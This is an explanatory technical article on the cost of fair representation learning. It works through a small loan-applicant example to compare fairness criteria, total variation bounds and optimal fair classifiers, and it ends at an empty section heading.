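# The cost of fair representation in machine learning

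## What a fair representation is and why it is used

A fair representation is an encoding of data about people from which no one can build a classifier that treats two groups very differently. A classifier is any rule that turns a description of a person into a yes or a no, such as granting or refusing a loan. A regulator or data owner limits how much the treatment may differ, for instance to five percentage points between the shares of men and women who get the loan. Every possible classifier that uses the encoding must stay within that limit, even one that a hostile user designs to break it. Encoding discards information, some of which may have helped predict who will repay. The cost of fair representation is any accuracy lost this way beyond what would be lost to fairness anyway.

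### Three parties and a loan

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) describes a setting with three parties. A credit bureau (the data producer) holds people's records, a bank (the data user) decides who gets a loan, and a government authority (the data regulator) oversees fair use. If the bank is trustworthy, the bureau can hand over the unaltered records, including group membership, and the bank trains a classifier that weighs accuracy against fairness. This approach is called fair classification. If the bank is not trustworthy, the bureau first runs each record through an encoder, which maps a person's features to a new description. The bank trains on these descriptions and its own knowledge of who repaid, and it receives only the encoded version of a new applicant's record.

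Someone can mistrust the bank without suspecting it of malice. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an adversarial user, who wants to discriminate, from an indifferent one, who wants accurate predictions and doesn't care whether they are fair. An encoding that limits how much the adversarial user can discriminate also limits the indifferent user, because the indifferent user cannot discriminate more than someone doing it as effectively as possible.

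Four letters are enough for the rest. X stands for a person's features, S for the sensitive attribute (the group membership, such as sex or race, by which one compares outcomes), Y for the target, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not, and Z for the representation that comes out of the encoder. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an abstract example small enough to work by hand. Turned into 800 loan applicants from two groups, A and D, with a long or short credit history as the only feature, it looks like this:

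| Group | Credit history | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 400 | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| D | long | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| D | short | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The last column gives the score, the probability that a person's label is positive given what the decision-maker knows about them. The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 75% in group A and 25% in group D.

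Ignore fairness for a moment. The most accurate classifier possible, the Bayes classifier, accepts everyone whose score is at least one half. In the example it accepts the 600 people with a long history, refuses the other 200, and makes 200 mistakes, all of them loans to people who default. (The tie at 0.50 could go either way without changing the number of mistakes.)

### Four ways to compare the groups

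Is this classifier fair? That depends on which rate one compares.

Demographic parity requires both groups to receive the positive decision at the same rate. The Bayes classifier badly violates this requirement, since it accepts 100% of group A and 50% of group D.

Equal opportunity asks for the same false negative rate, meaning the share of people who would repay and get refused anyway. The classifier refuses none of the 300 good payers in A and none of the 100 in D, so it passes. (Madras and colleagues apply the name to the error rate among people with Y = 0 instead, on the ground that which outcome counts as the advantaged one varies by domain.)

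Predictive equality requires the same false positive rate in each group, meaning the same share of future defaulters who get a loan. That rate is 100% in group A (100 out of 100) and 33% in group D (100 out of 300), so the classifier fails by 67 percentage points. Equalized odds requires both false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups. The classifier fails this too, because its false negative rate is 0% in both groups but its false positive rates differ.

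People disagree about which of these matters. Demographic parity does not depend on whether the groups differ in Y, and a decision-maker can satisfy it in bad faith. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an employer who interviews equal shares of both groups but deliberately picks unqualified members of one, expecting them to fail. Criteria based on error rates avoid this problem but assume the labels are correct. If past discrimination shaped the labels, equal error rates measured against them preserve that discrimination, and *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) cites this as a reason to prefer measures that don't use the labels.

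### What independence buys

Deleting the column S from the records does not work, because the other features often reveal a person's group. In redlining, for example, lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. In the table above, a bank that never sees S can still accept everyone with a long history, which leaves the two groups' acceptance rates 50 percentage points apart.

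What does work is to make Z statistically independent of S, so that each value of Z turns up equally often in both groups. Write g(z) for the probability that the bank accepts someone whose code is z. The acceptance rate in group s is then

P(accept | S = s) = Σ g(z) · P(Z = z | S = s), summed over all codes z.

The group enters this sum only through the second factor. If that factor is the same for both groups, so is the sum, for any g. Every classifier on Z therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof. The proof does not involve the target Y, so the guarantee holds whether the classifier predicts default, income or anything else. It holds only if the bank decides from Z alone, so it does not cover a bank that can match the codes to names and addresses in its own files.

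In the example, an encoder could leave the credit history of everyone in group D unchanged and replace that of each person in group A with "long" or "short" at random, with equal probability. About 200 of the 400 people in each group would then have each code, so any rule based only on the code would accept both groups at about the same rate. This encoder is randomised, because it assigns group A's codes by chance, and group-aware, because it uses S to determine which records to replace.

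The same argument applies separately to people who would repay and people who would default. If Z is independent of S within each of these two classes, every classifier on Z has equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups, which is equalized odds. Independence within the classes conflicts with overall independence when base rates differ. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate of repayment times the share of good payers accepted, plus the remainder times the share of defaulters accepted. If each share is the same in both groups and the base rates are 75% and 25%, the overall acceptance rates can be equal only if the two shares also equal each other. The classifier is then useless, because the bank accepts good payers and defaulters equally often. Whoever commissions a fair representation therefore has to choose the criterion first.

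Parikh and colleagues go further and argue that independence of either kind is the wrong ideal. Their main worry about the within-class version is that if one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease, forcing the encodings of sick patients to match across groups hides a difference that a doctor would want to see. This warning seems right, but it concerns which criterion to impose more than whether an encoding can enforce it.

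### How unfair the worst user can be

Exact independence is generally out of reach in practice, as *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, acknowledges. So one needs to know what happens when the two groups' codes are only roughly alike. The difference in acceptance rates under a rule g is the absolute value of

Σ g(z) · [P(Z = z | S = 1) − P(Z = z | S = 0)].

Think of a user who wants this to be as large as possible. Since g(z) lies between 0 and 1, the best plan is to accept every code that is more common in group 1 and refuse every code that is more common in group 0. The gap is then the sum of all the positive differences. Both distributions add up to one, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size, and the gap comes to half the sum of all the absolute differences:

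½ Σ |P(Z = z | S = 1) − P(Z = z | S = 0)|.

This quantity is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. Madras and colleagues use an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the average results that any yes-or-no test gives on the two distributions. The distance exactly equals the worst user's gap in acceptance rates.

Suppose the encoder above labels a quarter of group A "short" instead of half. Then 75% of group A and 50% of group D have the code "long", and the distance between the groups' code distributions is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. A bank that accepts only applicants coded "long" has a 25-point gap in acceptance rates between the groups, and no bank relying on these codes alone can have a larger one.

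The worst user accepts a code when the people carrying it are at least as likely to belong to group 1 as people in general are. This rule is also the best way to guess S from Z if mistakes about the two groups weigh equally. In the timid example the guess is wrong for 25% of group A and 50% of group D, an average of 37.5%. One minus twice that average is again 0.25, the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. McNamara and colleagues prove in their 2017 paper that this identity holds in general. The bureau can therefore audit its own encoder by training the best possible predictor of S from Z and measuring its average error across the two groups.

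For equalized odds, one computes the distance twice, once among people who would repay and once among those who would default. Each distance is the largest gap a user can cause in the corresponding error rate, and Madras and colleagues use the sum of the two distances to bound the combined gap.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a representation ε-fair if the gap in acceptance rates is at most ε for every classifier and every task. This is hard to check because a bureau has only a finite sample and an imperfect adversary, and a weak adversary makes an encoding look fairer than it is. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) used automated model selection to try to predict S from the output of eight encoding methods on six datasets. It concluded that deterministic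 neural encoders whose output is not rounded to a few values have serious trouble removing S. Part of the reason is that if an encoder gives different people different codes, a sufficiently clever user can recover the original data, including S. Luo and colleagues address the sampling problem by training an adversary on one part of the data and testing it on another, and they release an encoder only if a confidence bound on the gap stays below ε. Their proof still assumes that the adversary is optimal, which training can only approximate.

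### Where the idea came from

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, already separated a trusted data owner from a vendor whom nobody needs to trust. Their example was an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to choose the card offer each visitor saw. Their scheme required someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it did not say how to treat people outside the original set.

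Zemel and colleagues turned this into a learning problem two years later. Their encoder probabilistically assigns each person to one of a fixed number of prototypes, which are typical points in the feature space. Training balances three aims: the two groups should land on each prototype equally often, the prototypes should allow a good reconstruction of X, and they should predict Y. The loss term for the first aim is the sum of absolute differences between the groups' average assignment probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance between the groups if the user sees only a randomly drawn prototype for each person. A user who saw each person's full list of probabilities could sometimes treat the groups more unequally, and Zemel and colleagues' proof covers only classifiers that take a weighted average of those probabilities. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still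 uses the method as a baseline.

The idea was attractive because a fair encoding can be reused. Zemel and colleagues argued that it can "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" and can also serve other prediction tasks. It may not stay accurate on those tasks, however.

### Why encode at all

One objection to fair representations is that researchers can solve fair classification directly. Menon and Williamson had derived a closed-form solution to a standard version of the problem by 2018. A bank that wants to be fair can train a fair classifier on its original records, which contain more information than any encoding would keep. Cerrato and colleagues add that neural encoders are hard to interpret, and that if the law allows the use of S at decision time, adjusting the outputs of an ordinary classifier is provably optimal.

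McNamara and colleagues answer that fair classification relies on the user to run the fair classifier it produces, whereas encoding limits what users can do even if they have no intention of running one. After ten years of work in the field, Cerrato and colleagues also regard this separation of roles as the only advantage that encodings alone can offer. A firm that holds the data, makes the decisions and has everyone's trust therefore has little reason to encode, although McNamara and colleagues think that checks and balances can justify separating the roles even inside one organisation. The separation also suits cases where the bureau lacks the labels, for instance because a bank keeps its record of defaults confidential.

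The cost has the same source as the benefit, because the encoder has no information about who will use its output. In the version that tosses a fair coin for everyone in group A, about 150 people who would repay carry the code "short", together with the 200 people in group D who would all default. The code prevents a hostile bank from using it to favour one group, but a well-meaning bank can't use it to find the 150 either, and will turn them away if it refuses everyone with that code. A fair classifier with the full records might have had to refuse some of them too, so not all of this loss is due to the encoding.

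## Separating the cost of the representation from the cost of fairness

How much of a bank's loss comes from the encoding depends on how well the bank could have done with the full records while treating both groups equally. The data on the 800 loan applicants are enough to work this out. Dividing the counts in the table by 800 recovers the probability distribution that Agarwal and Deshpande use. From here on, groups A and D are called a and b, and x1 and x2 stand for a long and a short credit history.

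| Feature | Group | Probability with Y = 1 | Probability with Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | a | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| x1 | b | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| x2 | b | 0 | 1/4 |

### Three error levels

The Bayes classifier's 200 mistakes among 800 applicants come to an error of 0.25.

Under demographic parity, the best rule accepts everyone in group b with a long history and accepts each person in group a with probability one half, so half of each group gets a loan. Its error is 0.375, because it refuses half of group a and three quarters of those people would have repaid.

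Finally, suppose the bureau gives every applicant the same code. This constant encoding is a fair representation under any of the four criteria, since a bank that sees only the code can't tell applicants apart. It is also useless, because half of all applicants would repay, so the bank's error is 0.5 whether it accepts or refuses everyone.

The error of the best classifier on Z then splits into three parts:

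error on Z = Bayes error + price of fairness + cost of fair representation

0.5 = 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125

The price of fairness is the error of the optimal fair classifier minus the Bayes error. The cost of fair representation is the error of the best classifier on Z minus the error of the optimal fair classifier on the original data. The two happen to be equal for the constant encoding, but they differ for the encoder that tosses a fair coin for everyone in group a. With this encoder, a bank that accepts the code "long" and refuses "short" has an error of 0.375, the same as the optimal fair classifier, so the cost of fair representation is zero. The bank refuses the roughly 150 good payers who end up with the code "short", but fairness alone would have caused that loss.

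Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study how much accuracy a classifier must lose to meet a given fairness demand. They stress that this loss is inherent in the problem, whatever technique is used. The loss never shrinks as the demand tightens, and it is zero as long as the Bayes classifier already meets the demand. In the example, a regulator who permits the Bayes classifier's 50-point gap adds no error. Each percentage point cut from that gap adds a quarter of a percentage point to the error, up to 12.5 points at exact parity.

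### Why the cost is never negative

Take any rule g that accepts a person with code z with probability g(z). Seen from the original data, the rule accepts someone with features x and group s with probability

Σ g(z) · P(Z = z | X = x, S = s), summed over all codes z.

A classifier applied to Z is also a classifier on the original data, possibly a randomised one, and it is fair if Z is a fair representation. The classifiers on a fair Z are therefore a subset of the fair classifiers on the original data, so the best of them cannot outperform the best fair classifier on the original data.

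The argument requires that the encoder use no information about Y beyond what X and S provide. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, include this condition in their definition of a representation by requiring Z to be independent of Y given X and S. If a bureau used an applicant's later repayments in the encoding, it could produce codes that predict Y better than any classifier on X and S, and the cost would be negative.

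Agarwal and Deshpande define the cost in words as above, as the accuracy lost relative to the optimal fair classifier. But the second term of their printed formula is the Bayes error, the minimum error over all randomised classifiers on the original data, fair or not. Under that formula, the constant encoding in the example would have a cost of 0.25, and no exactly fair representation could have a cost below 0.125. Yet they later prove that a representation with zero cost always exists. This theorem is true only under the definition in words, so the formula must be missing the word "fair".

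### What the wrong comparison does

It is easy to make the same mistake in an experiment, where the natural baseline is an ordinary classifier trained on the raw data. Comparing the encoder with that baseline includes the cost of fairness in the encoder's cost. In the example, this doubles the cost of the constant encoding from 0.125 to 0.25 and gives the coin-tossing encoder a cost of 0.125 when its actual cost is zero. A regulator who believed the figure for the coin-tossing encoder might drop the encoding and ask the bank to run a fair classifier instead, expecting accuracy to rise by 12.5 percentage points. Accuracy would not rise, and the regulator would lose the encoding's protection against a hostile bank.

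Some theoretical results can be misread in the same way. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. This is because a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate, and one shared acceptance rate cannot be close to two distant base rates. The paper correctly presents the bound as a limit on every method of learning fair representations, but Zhao and Gordon also remark that it holds when the feature map is the identity, which means the data is not encoded at all. It therefore bounds the cost of fairness and gives no reason to prefer raw data to encoded data. In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.5, and the optimal fair classifier on the full records has an error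 rate of 0.5 in group a and 0.25 in group b.

The three-part split assumes the best possible classifier at each level, but trained classifiers fall short of that. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026), which uses "representation" to mean the groups' shares of the data, not encoding, breaks down the measured gap between a trained fair classifier and a trained ordinary one. The gap equals the price of fairness, plus the fair classifier's shortfall from the best fair one, minus the ordinary classifier's shortfall from its own best. If a minority makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the patients a hospital will see, the ordinary classifier's shortfall can be large enough that fairness seems to improve accuracy. Similarly, a badly trained fair baseline can make any encoding seem to lose little accuracy.

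Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimate the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach under given fairness constraints, and attribute the gap between that maximum and a method's actual accuracy to the method. On standard tabular datasets, the leading fair-classification methods came close to the maximum, so they are reasonable baselines there, though less clearly so elsewhere.

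### The cost of mistrust

McNamara and colleagues measure something similar, which they call the cost of mistrust. It compares the best values of a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness:

cost of mistrust = min over g of [R_Y(g) − λ·R_S(g)] − min over h of [R_Y(h) − λ·R_S(h)]

Here g ranges over classifiers on Z and h over classifiers on the original data. R_Y is a weighted error rate for predicting Y, with weight c_Y on false positives and 1 − c_Y on false negatives. When c_Y is one half, R_Y is half the ordinary error rate. R_S is defined the same way, with S and c_S in place of Y and c_Y, so it measures the error when each decision is used as a guess at the person's group. A large R_S is desirable because it means the decisions predict group membership poorly. The number λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy and must be the same in both terms.

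This definition does not require the representation to be fair. Unaltered records have a cost of mistrust of zero for every λ, because they take no options away from the user, but a bank that receives them could accept all of group a and none of group b. The definition also assumes, unusually, that the user minimises the weighted sum while receiving only Z. As McNamara and colleagues concede, someone without access to S cannot estimate the fairness term.

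The cost of mistrust can be positive even when no accuracy is lost. An example in their appendix has a feature with two equally common values. Of the people with the first value, 60% belong to group 1 and 30% have Y = 1. For the second value the figures are 40% and 50%. The encoder merges the two values, λ is 1, and c_Y and c_S are one half. With the original data, the best user refuses the first value and accepts the second, and is wrong 40% of the time. With the merged code, the best user refuses everyone and is also wrong 40% of the time. The cost of mistrust is still 0.05, all of it from R_S. The rule on the original data accepts 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, so it predicts S worse than chance, and the weighted sum rewards that. Under demographic parity, the same 20-point gap is a violation. The only fair classifiers on this feature treat both values alike, and the best of them is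 also wrong 40% of the time, so the cost of fair representation is zero.

The cost of mistrust can also be lower than the cost of fair representation, which matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee. McNamara and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost of mistrust, but Agarwal and Deshpande point out that it does not imply a bound on the cost of fair representation. For example, if λ, c_Y and c_S are all one half and S = 1 means group a, the weighted sum, in units of ordinary error, is the error rate plus a quarter of the gap in acceptance rates (group a's rate minus group b's), apart from a constant. Its minimum is 0.375 on the original data and 0.5 on the constant code, so the cost of mistrust is 0.125. If the regulator permits a gap of 25 points, the optimal fair classifier uses all of it and has an error of 0.3125. The constant code's error is 0.5, so its cost of fair representation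 is 0.1875, which exceeds a bound of 0.125 that would be correct for the cost of mistrust. The two costs differ because the weighted sum counts the 25-point gap as a loss, while the regulator's limit allows it without penalty.

A bound carries over in one special case, when the representation satisfies demographic parity exactly and c_S equals group 1's share of the population. R_S then has the same value for every classifier that satisfies parity, including every classifier on Z. A user with the original data could pick the optimal fair classifier, and might find one with a better weighted sum. The cost of mistrust is therefore at least as large as the cost of fair representation in the same units. Outside this case, using a bound on one cost as a bound on the other requires a separate argument.

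### Choices to fix before quoting a cost

The number depends heavily on the fairness criterion. These are the figures for the constant encoding in the running example, with exact fairness in each row:

| Criterion | Best fair error | Price of fairness | Cost of constant encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Demographic parity | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Predictive equality | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
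| Equalized odds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Bayes classifier already satisfies equal opportunity, so the encoding causes the whole loss in that row. Under predictive equality, the best rule accepts a third of group a and everyone in group b with a long history. Equalized odds is the most restrictive criterion here. Everyone in group a looks alike, so any rule accepts that group's good payers and defaulters at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires the same in group b, so no rule can do better than chance. The encoding adds no loss in the last row only because the fairness constraint has already caused all the loss that the encoding could have caused.

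It matters just as much that both sides of the comparison have the same fairness tolerance. The best classifier on the codes of the timid encoder, which relabels only a quarter of group a as "short", has an error of 0.3125. Measured against the best exactly fair classifier, the encoder's cost would be −0.0625, but only because it is allowed 25 points of unfairness. Measured against the best classifier with the same allowance, its cost is zero. Kozdoba and colleagues plot the lowest attainable error for representations against the limit on the total variation distance between the groups' codes. For demographic parity, the cost is the gap between this curve and the curve for fair classifiers at the same limit. If the fairness guarantee is statistical, its failure probability should be reported too. The guarantee that Luo and colleagues give holds with probability 1 − δ, so there is a chance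 of up to δ that the algorithm returns an encoder that exceeds its unfairness limit, which can make its cost look too low.

The baseline may be group-aware or group-blind. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) gives the two usual reasons for a group-blind rule: the law may forbid the direct use of S, or S may be unavailable when the decision is due. In the running example, a group-blind rule uses only the length of the credit history. It accepts group a at the rate for long histories and group b at the average of the rates for long and short ones. These are equal only if the rule does not depend on the history, so the best fair error is 0.5. The constant encoding then has a cost of zero, and the coin-tossing encoder has a cost of −0.125. This gain is real if the law lets the bureau, but not the bank, use S, but it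 comes from the permission to use S, and a fair classifier with that permission could have done equally well.

A group-blind baseline can also depend on S indirectly. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that methods which use S in training to produce a group-blind classifier generally give worse trade-offs between accuracy and parity. It also shows that these methods indirectly treat people differently by group when other features correlate with S. Divol and Gaucher prove that, when predicting a quantity such as a salary, the optimal fair group-blind predictor effectively relies on an estimate of S.

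Forbidding randomised classifiers has the same effect on the example. A deterministic rule must accept all of group a or none of it, and must treat group b the same way, so the best fair error is again 0.5. If the encoder may randomise, the baseline should be allowed to as well. There are decent reasons to forbid randomisation, and Agarwal and Deshpande mention that the same person could get different answers on different days, but a randomised encoder has this problem too, because the bureau randomises instead of the bank.

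The last choice is the target, Y. A representation has a single cost only when the bureau knows Y, because the cost depends on the target. The constant encoding, for example, has a cost of 0.125 for predicting repayment under demographic parity and zero for a target that the records cannot predict. A cost quoted without a target must therefore be a worst case or an average over a stated set of tasks.

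## Finding the best fair classifier on the original features

The figure of 0.375 for the optimal fair classifier was stated without a derivation. If one knows the full data distribution and may use the sensitive attribute, a short procedure finds the optimum exactly.

### Demographic parity

Agarwal and Deshpande start by dividing the population into cells, each containing all the people with identical records. The running example has three cells: group a, where everyone has a long history; group b with a long history; and group b with a short history. Everyone in a cell has the same score.

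1. Within each group, sort the cells from the highest score to the lowest, merging cells with equal scores.
2. Pick an acceptance rate r.
3. In each group, accept people from the top of the list until a fraction r of the group is in. If the cut falls inside a cell, accept a random part of that cell.
4. Compare the errors for different values of r and keep the best.

Any rule built this way satisfies parity, since both groups have acceptance rate r. It is also the most accurate rule with that rate. Suppose another rule accepts a person with score 0.4 and refuses a person with score 0.7 in the same group. The expected number of mistakes on these two is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Swapping the decisions leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and cuts the expected mistakes to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The same kind of swap improves any rule that doesn't accept the highest-scoring people in each group, so no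 such rule is optimal.

The last step looks like a search over infinitely many values of r, but a few are enough. Accepting a person with score u instead of refusing them changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − u) − u = 1 − 2u. If r rises slightly, the bank accepts a thin extra slice of each group. Write u_a and u_b for the scores of those slices. The error then changes at the rate

P(S = a) · (1 − 2u_a) + P(S = b) · (1 − 2u_b).

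As long as both slices come from the same cells, this rate is constant and the error is linear in r. When r passes the end of a cell in either group, the next cell has a lower score and the rate goes up. The error is therefore piecewise linear and convex in r, so its minimum lies at a corner or an endpoint. Agarwal and Deshpande call these points score boundaries. With 20 cells in one group and 30 in the other, there are at most 50.

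In the running example the boundaries are 0, 1/2 and 1.

| r | Group a | Group b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuse everyone | refuse everyone | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | accept a random half | accept long histories only | 0.375 |
| 1 | accept everyone | accept everyone | 0.5 |

Up to r = 1/2 the slices have scores of 0.75 and 0.5, so the slope is ½(−0.5) + ½(0) = −0.25. Beyond that point group b has only people with a score of zero left, and the slope becomes ½(−0.5) + ½(1) = +0.25. The error is a V with its lowest point at r = 1/2. (Agarwal and Deshpande also build an encoder from the slices between boundaries.)

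### What the coin toss is worth

A deterministic rule must give everyone in a cell the same decision, so the best one that satisfies parity has an error of 0.5 in the running example. The coin toss therefore raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

Without a fairness constraint, the bank never gains by tossing a coin, because it can decide each cell separately, and accepting or refusing the whole cell is at least as good as any mixture of the two. Under parity, the right decision for one cell also depends on how many people the bank accepts from the others.

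Randomisation has an advantage when many people share the same score. If scores are continuously distributed, a threshold can select any fraction of a group without randomisation. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that deterministic rules are enough in the continuous case, but that discrete features can make randomisation necessary. Randomisation matters most for data with a few categorical columns, and much less for data with many continuous measurements.

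Even in coarse data, the coin toss may apply to few people. There is always a best r at which a cell ends in one of the two groups, so the bank has to split at most one cell, in the other group. It can avoid splitting even that cell if the regulator permits a gap at least as large as the cell's share of its group. The bank can then accept the whole cell when its score is at least one half and refuse it otherwise, and the error will not exceed that of the exactly fair optimum. This doesn't help much in the running example, where the split cell is all of group a and accepting it whole brings back the Bayes classifier with its 50-point gap.

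### Equal error rates

For predictive equality, r is the false positive rate instead of the acceptance rate. In each group, the bank accepts applicants from the highest score down until it has accepted a fraction r of that group's future defaulters, and the two groups usually end up with different acceptance rates. Cells with a score of 1 contain no defaulters, so the bank accepts them even at r = 0.

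The error is again convex and piecewise linear. For each additional defaulter the bank accepts from a cell with score u, it also accepts u/(1 − u) good payers on average. The number of mistakes therefore changes by 1 − u/(1 − u), which grows as u falls. The bank only needs to check the values of r at which a cell in one of the groups ends. In the example these are 0, 1/3 and 1, since group b's long-history cell holds a third of that group's defaulters. The errors at these values are 0.5, 0.417 and 0.5, so r = 1/3 is best.

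The proof for equal opportunity is the same, with r as the share of good payers accepted, so Agarwal and Deshpande omit the details. Accepting one more good payer now means accepting (1 − u)/u more defaulters. In the example, the error keeps falling as r rises to 1, where the bank accepts every good payer in both groups. That rule is the Bayes classifier, so the bank doesn't need the coin.

For a small table it is easier to treat all the criteria at once. Let p, q and t be the probabilities of accepting someone from group a, from group b with a long history, and from group b with a short history. Each cell adds its share of the population times 1 − 2u to the error, so any rule has

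error = 0.5 − 0.25p + 0·q + 0.25t.

Each fairness criterion is a linear equation in the same three numbers.

| Criterion | Equation | Best p, q, t | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | p = (q + t)/2 | 1/2, 1, 0 | 0.375 |
| Predictive equality | p = (q + 2t)/3 | 1/3, 1, 0 | 0.417 |
| Equal opportunity | p = q | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| Equalized odds | p = q = t | any equal values | 0.5 |

Minimising a linear expression under linear constraints is a linear program, which standard software can solve for thousands of cells. Menon and Williamson point out that this also works for approximate fairness, where an upper limit on the gap replaces the equation. Equalized odds adds a second equation, and Zeng and colleagues extend their analysis of optimal classifiers to it, though the proof is much longer.

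### Thresholds and weights

The same classifiers can also be described by thresholds on the score. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, start from a weighted objective instead of a fixed limit on unfairness. They minimise R_Y − λ·R_S, the weighted sum that also appears in the cost of mistrust. Apart from a constant, this sum is the average over all applicants of

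g(x) · [c_Y − P(Y = 1 | x) − λ · (c_S − P(S = 1 | x))],

where g(x) is the probability of accepting someone with record x. The best choice is to accept whenever the bracket is negative, which means whenever

P(Y = 1 | x) > c_Y + λ · (P(S = 1 | x) − c_S).

With λ = 0 and c_Y = 1/2, this is the Bayes classifier. With a positive λ, the threshold rises with a person's probability of belonging to group 1. If the records don't include S, this probability has to be estimated, and the threshold varies from person to person. If the records include S, the probability is 0 or 1, and the threshold is c_Y + λ(1 − c_S) for everyone in group 1 and c_Y − λc_S for everyone in group 0.

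The rule is deterministic except at ties, where any decision is equally good. Randomisation helps at these ties, as the example shows. If c_Y and c_S are both one half and group a is group 1, then at λ = 1/2 the thresholds are 0.75 for group a and 0.25 for group b. Everyone in group a has a score of exactly 0.75, so the bank can accept any fraction of them without changing the weighted sum. If λ is slightly smaller, the best rule accepts all of group a, and if it is slightly larger, the best rule accepts none. Someone searching for the fair baseline by trying many values of λ would therefore jump from a 50-point gap in favour of group a to a 50-point gap in favour of group b. They would find the parity rule only if they noticed the tie and broke it with a fair coin.

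Meeting a stated limit on the gap requires a slightly different form of the thresholds. Let a be the group that the Bayes classifier favours, and let P(a) be its share of the population. Let P(a, 1) and P(a, 0) be the shares of the population in group a with Y = 1 and Y = 0, respectively.

| Criterion | Threshold in group a | Threshold in group b |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + μ/(2P(a)) | 1/2 − μ/(2P(b)) |
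| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − μ/P(a, 1)) | 1/(2 + μ/P(b, 1)) |
| Predictive equality | (P(a, 0) + μ)/(2P(a, 0) + μ) | (P(b, 0) − μ)/(2P(b, 0) − μ) |

Zeng and colleagues derive all three rows. (Their printed corollary omits the factor of 2 under μ in the first row, but their general formula includes it.) The number μ is the error that the bank would save per unit of extra gap. For parity in the example, μ is 1/4, which again gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25. The threshold moves further in a smaller group because each changed decision there changes the group's acceptance rate more, which justifies giving up more accuracy per decision.

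As μ increases from zero, the gap shrinks or stays the same, so one can find the right μ by repeatedly halving an interval. The calculation needs only a score and a group label for each person. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the optimal fair error without any features. The method assumes that no positive fraction of a group shares the same score between 0 and 1, which is not true in the running example.

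Menon and Williamson prove that the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint is a convex function of the permitted gap, as do Zeng and colleagues. Each percentage point cut from the gap therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. If the optimal fair error has been computed at only a few tolerances, a straight line between two of those points gives an upper bound on the error between them.

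### More groups and more classes

If the bank chooses between refusing, a small loan and a large loan, each applicant's score is a list of three probabilities, and there is no longer an obvious way to rank the applicants in a group. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2023) solves this general case for demographic parity using geometry. It treats each applicant as a point whose coordinates are the class probabilities. Each class has a corner, the point where its probability is 1 and the others are 0, and assigning an applicant to a class moves their point to that corner. If distance is measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, the point moves a distance of one minus the probability of the chosen class, which is the chance that the decision is wrong. The average distance moved is therefore the error rate.

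The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the mass of one must move to turn it into the other. A Wasserstein barycenter of several distributions is a kind of average, a distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of Wasserstein distances to them. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same share of its people at each corner. Xian and colleagues show that the best common shares form a barycenter, restricted to the corners, of the groups' score distributions, with each group weighted by its size. The smallest error a fair classifier can achieve is the weighted sum of the distances from the groups' score distributions to this barycenter.

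In the running example, the scores lie on a line from 0 to 1. All of group a sits at 0.75, so moving half of it to 1 and half to 0 takes an average distance of ½(0.25) + ½(0.75) = 0.5. In group b, half moves from 0.5 to 1 and the rest stays at 0, for an average of 0.25. With the groups weighted equally, the overall average is 0.375. With two classes, moving a given fraction of a group to 1 takes the least distance when the highest points are moved, so accepting from the top is a special case of the general problem. For finitely many scores, the general problem is also a linear program, and it can allow approximate parity by letting the groups' shares differ up to a limit.

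In practice the scores come from a trained model and are somewhat wrong. Xian and colleagues show that with estimated scores, their method's error exceeds the fair optimum by at most the average absolute error in the class probabilities, summed over classes. With two classes, scores that are off by 0.02 on average add at most 0.04, so a baseline computed from them can make the error added by an encoder look up to 0.04 too small. This bound assumes that one knows how features are distributed in each group, and a finite sample adds further error.

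### A lower bound from the base rates

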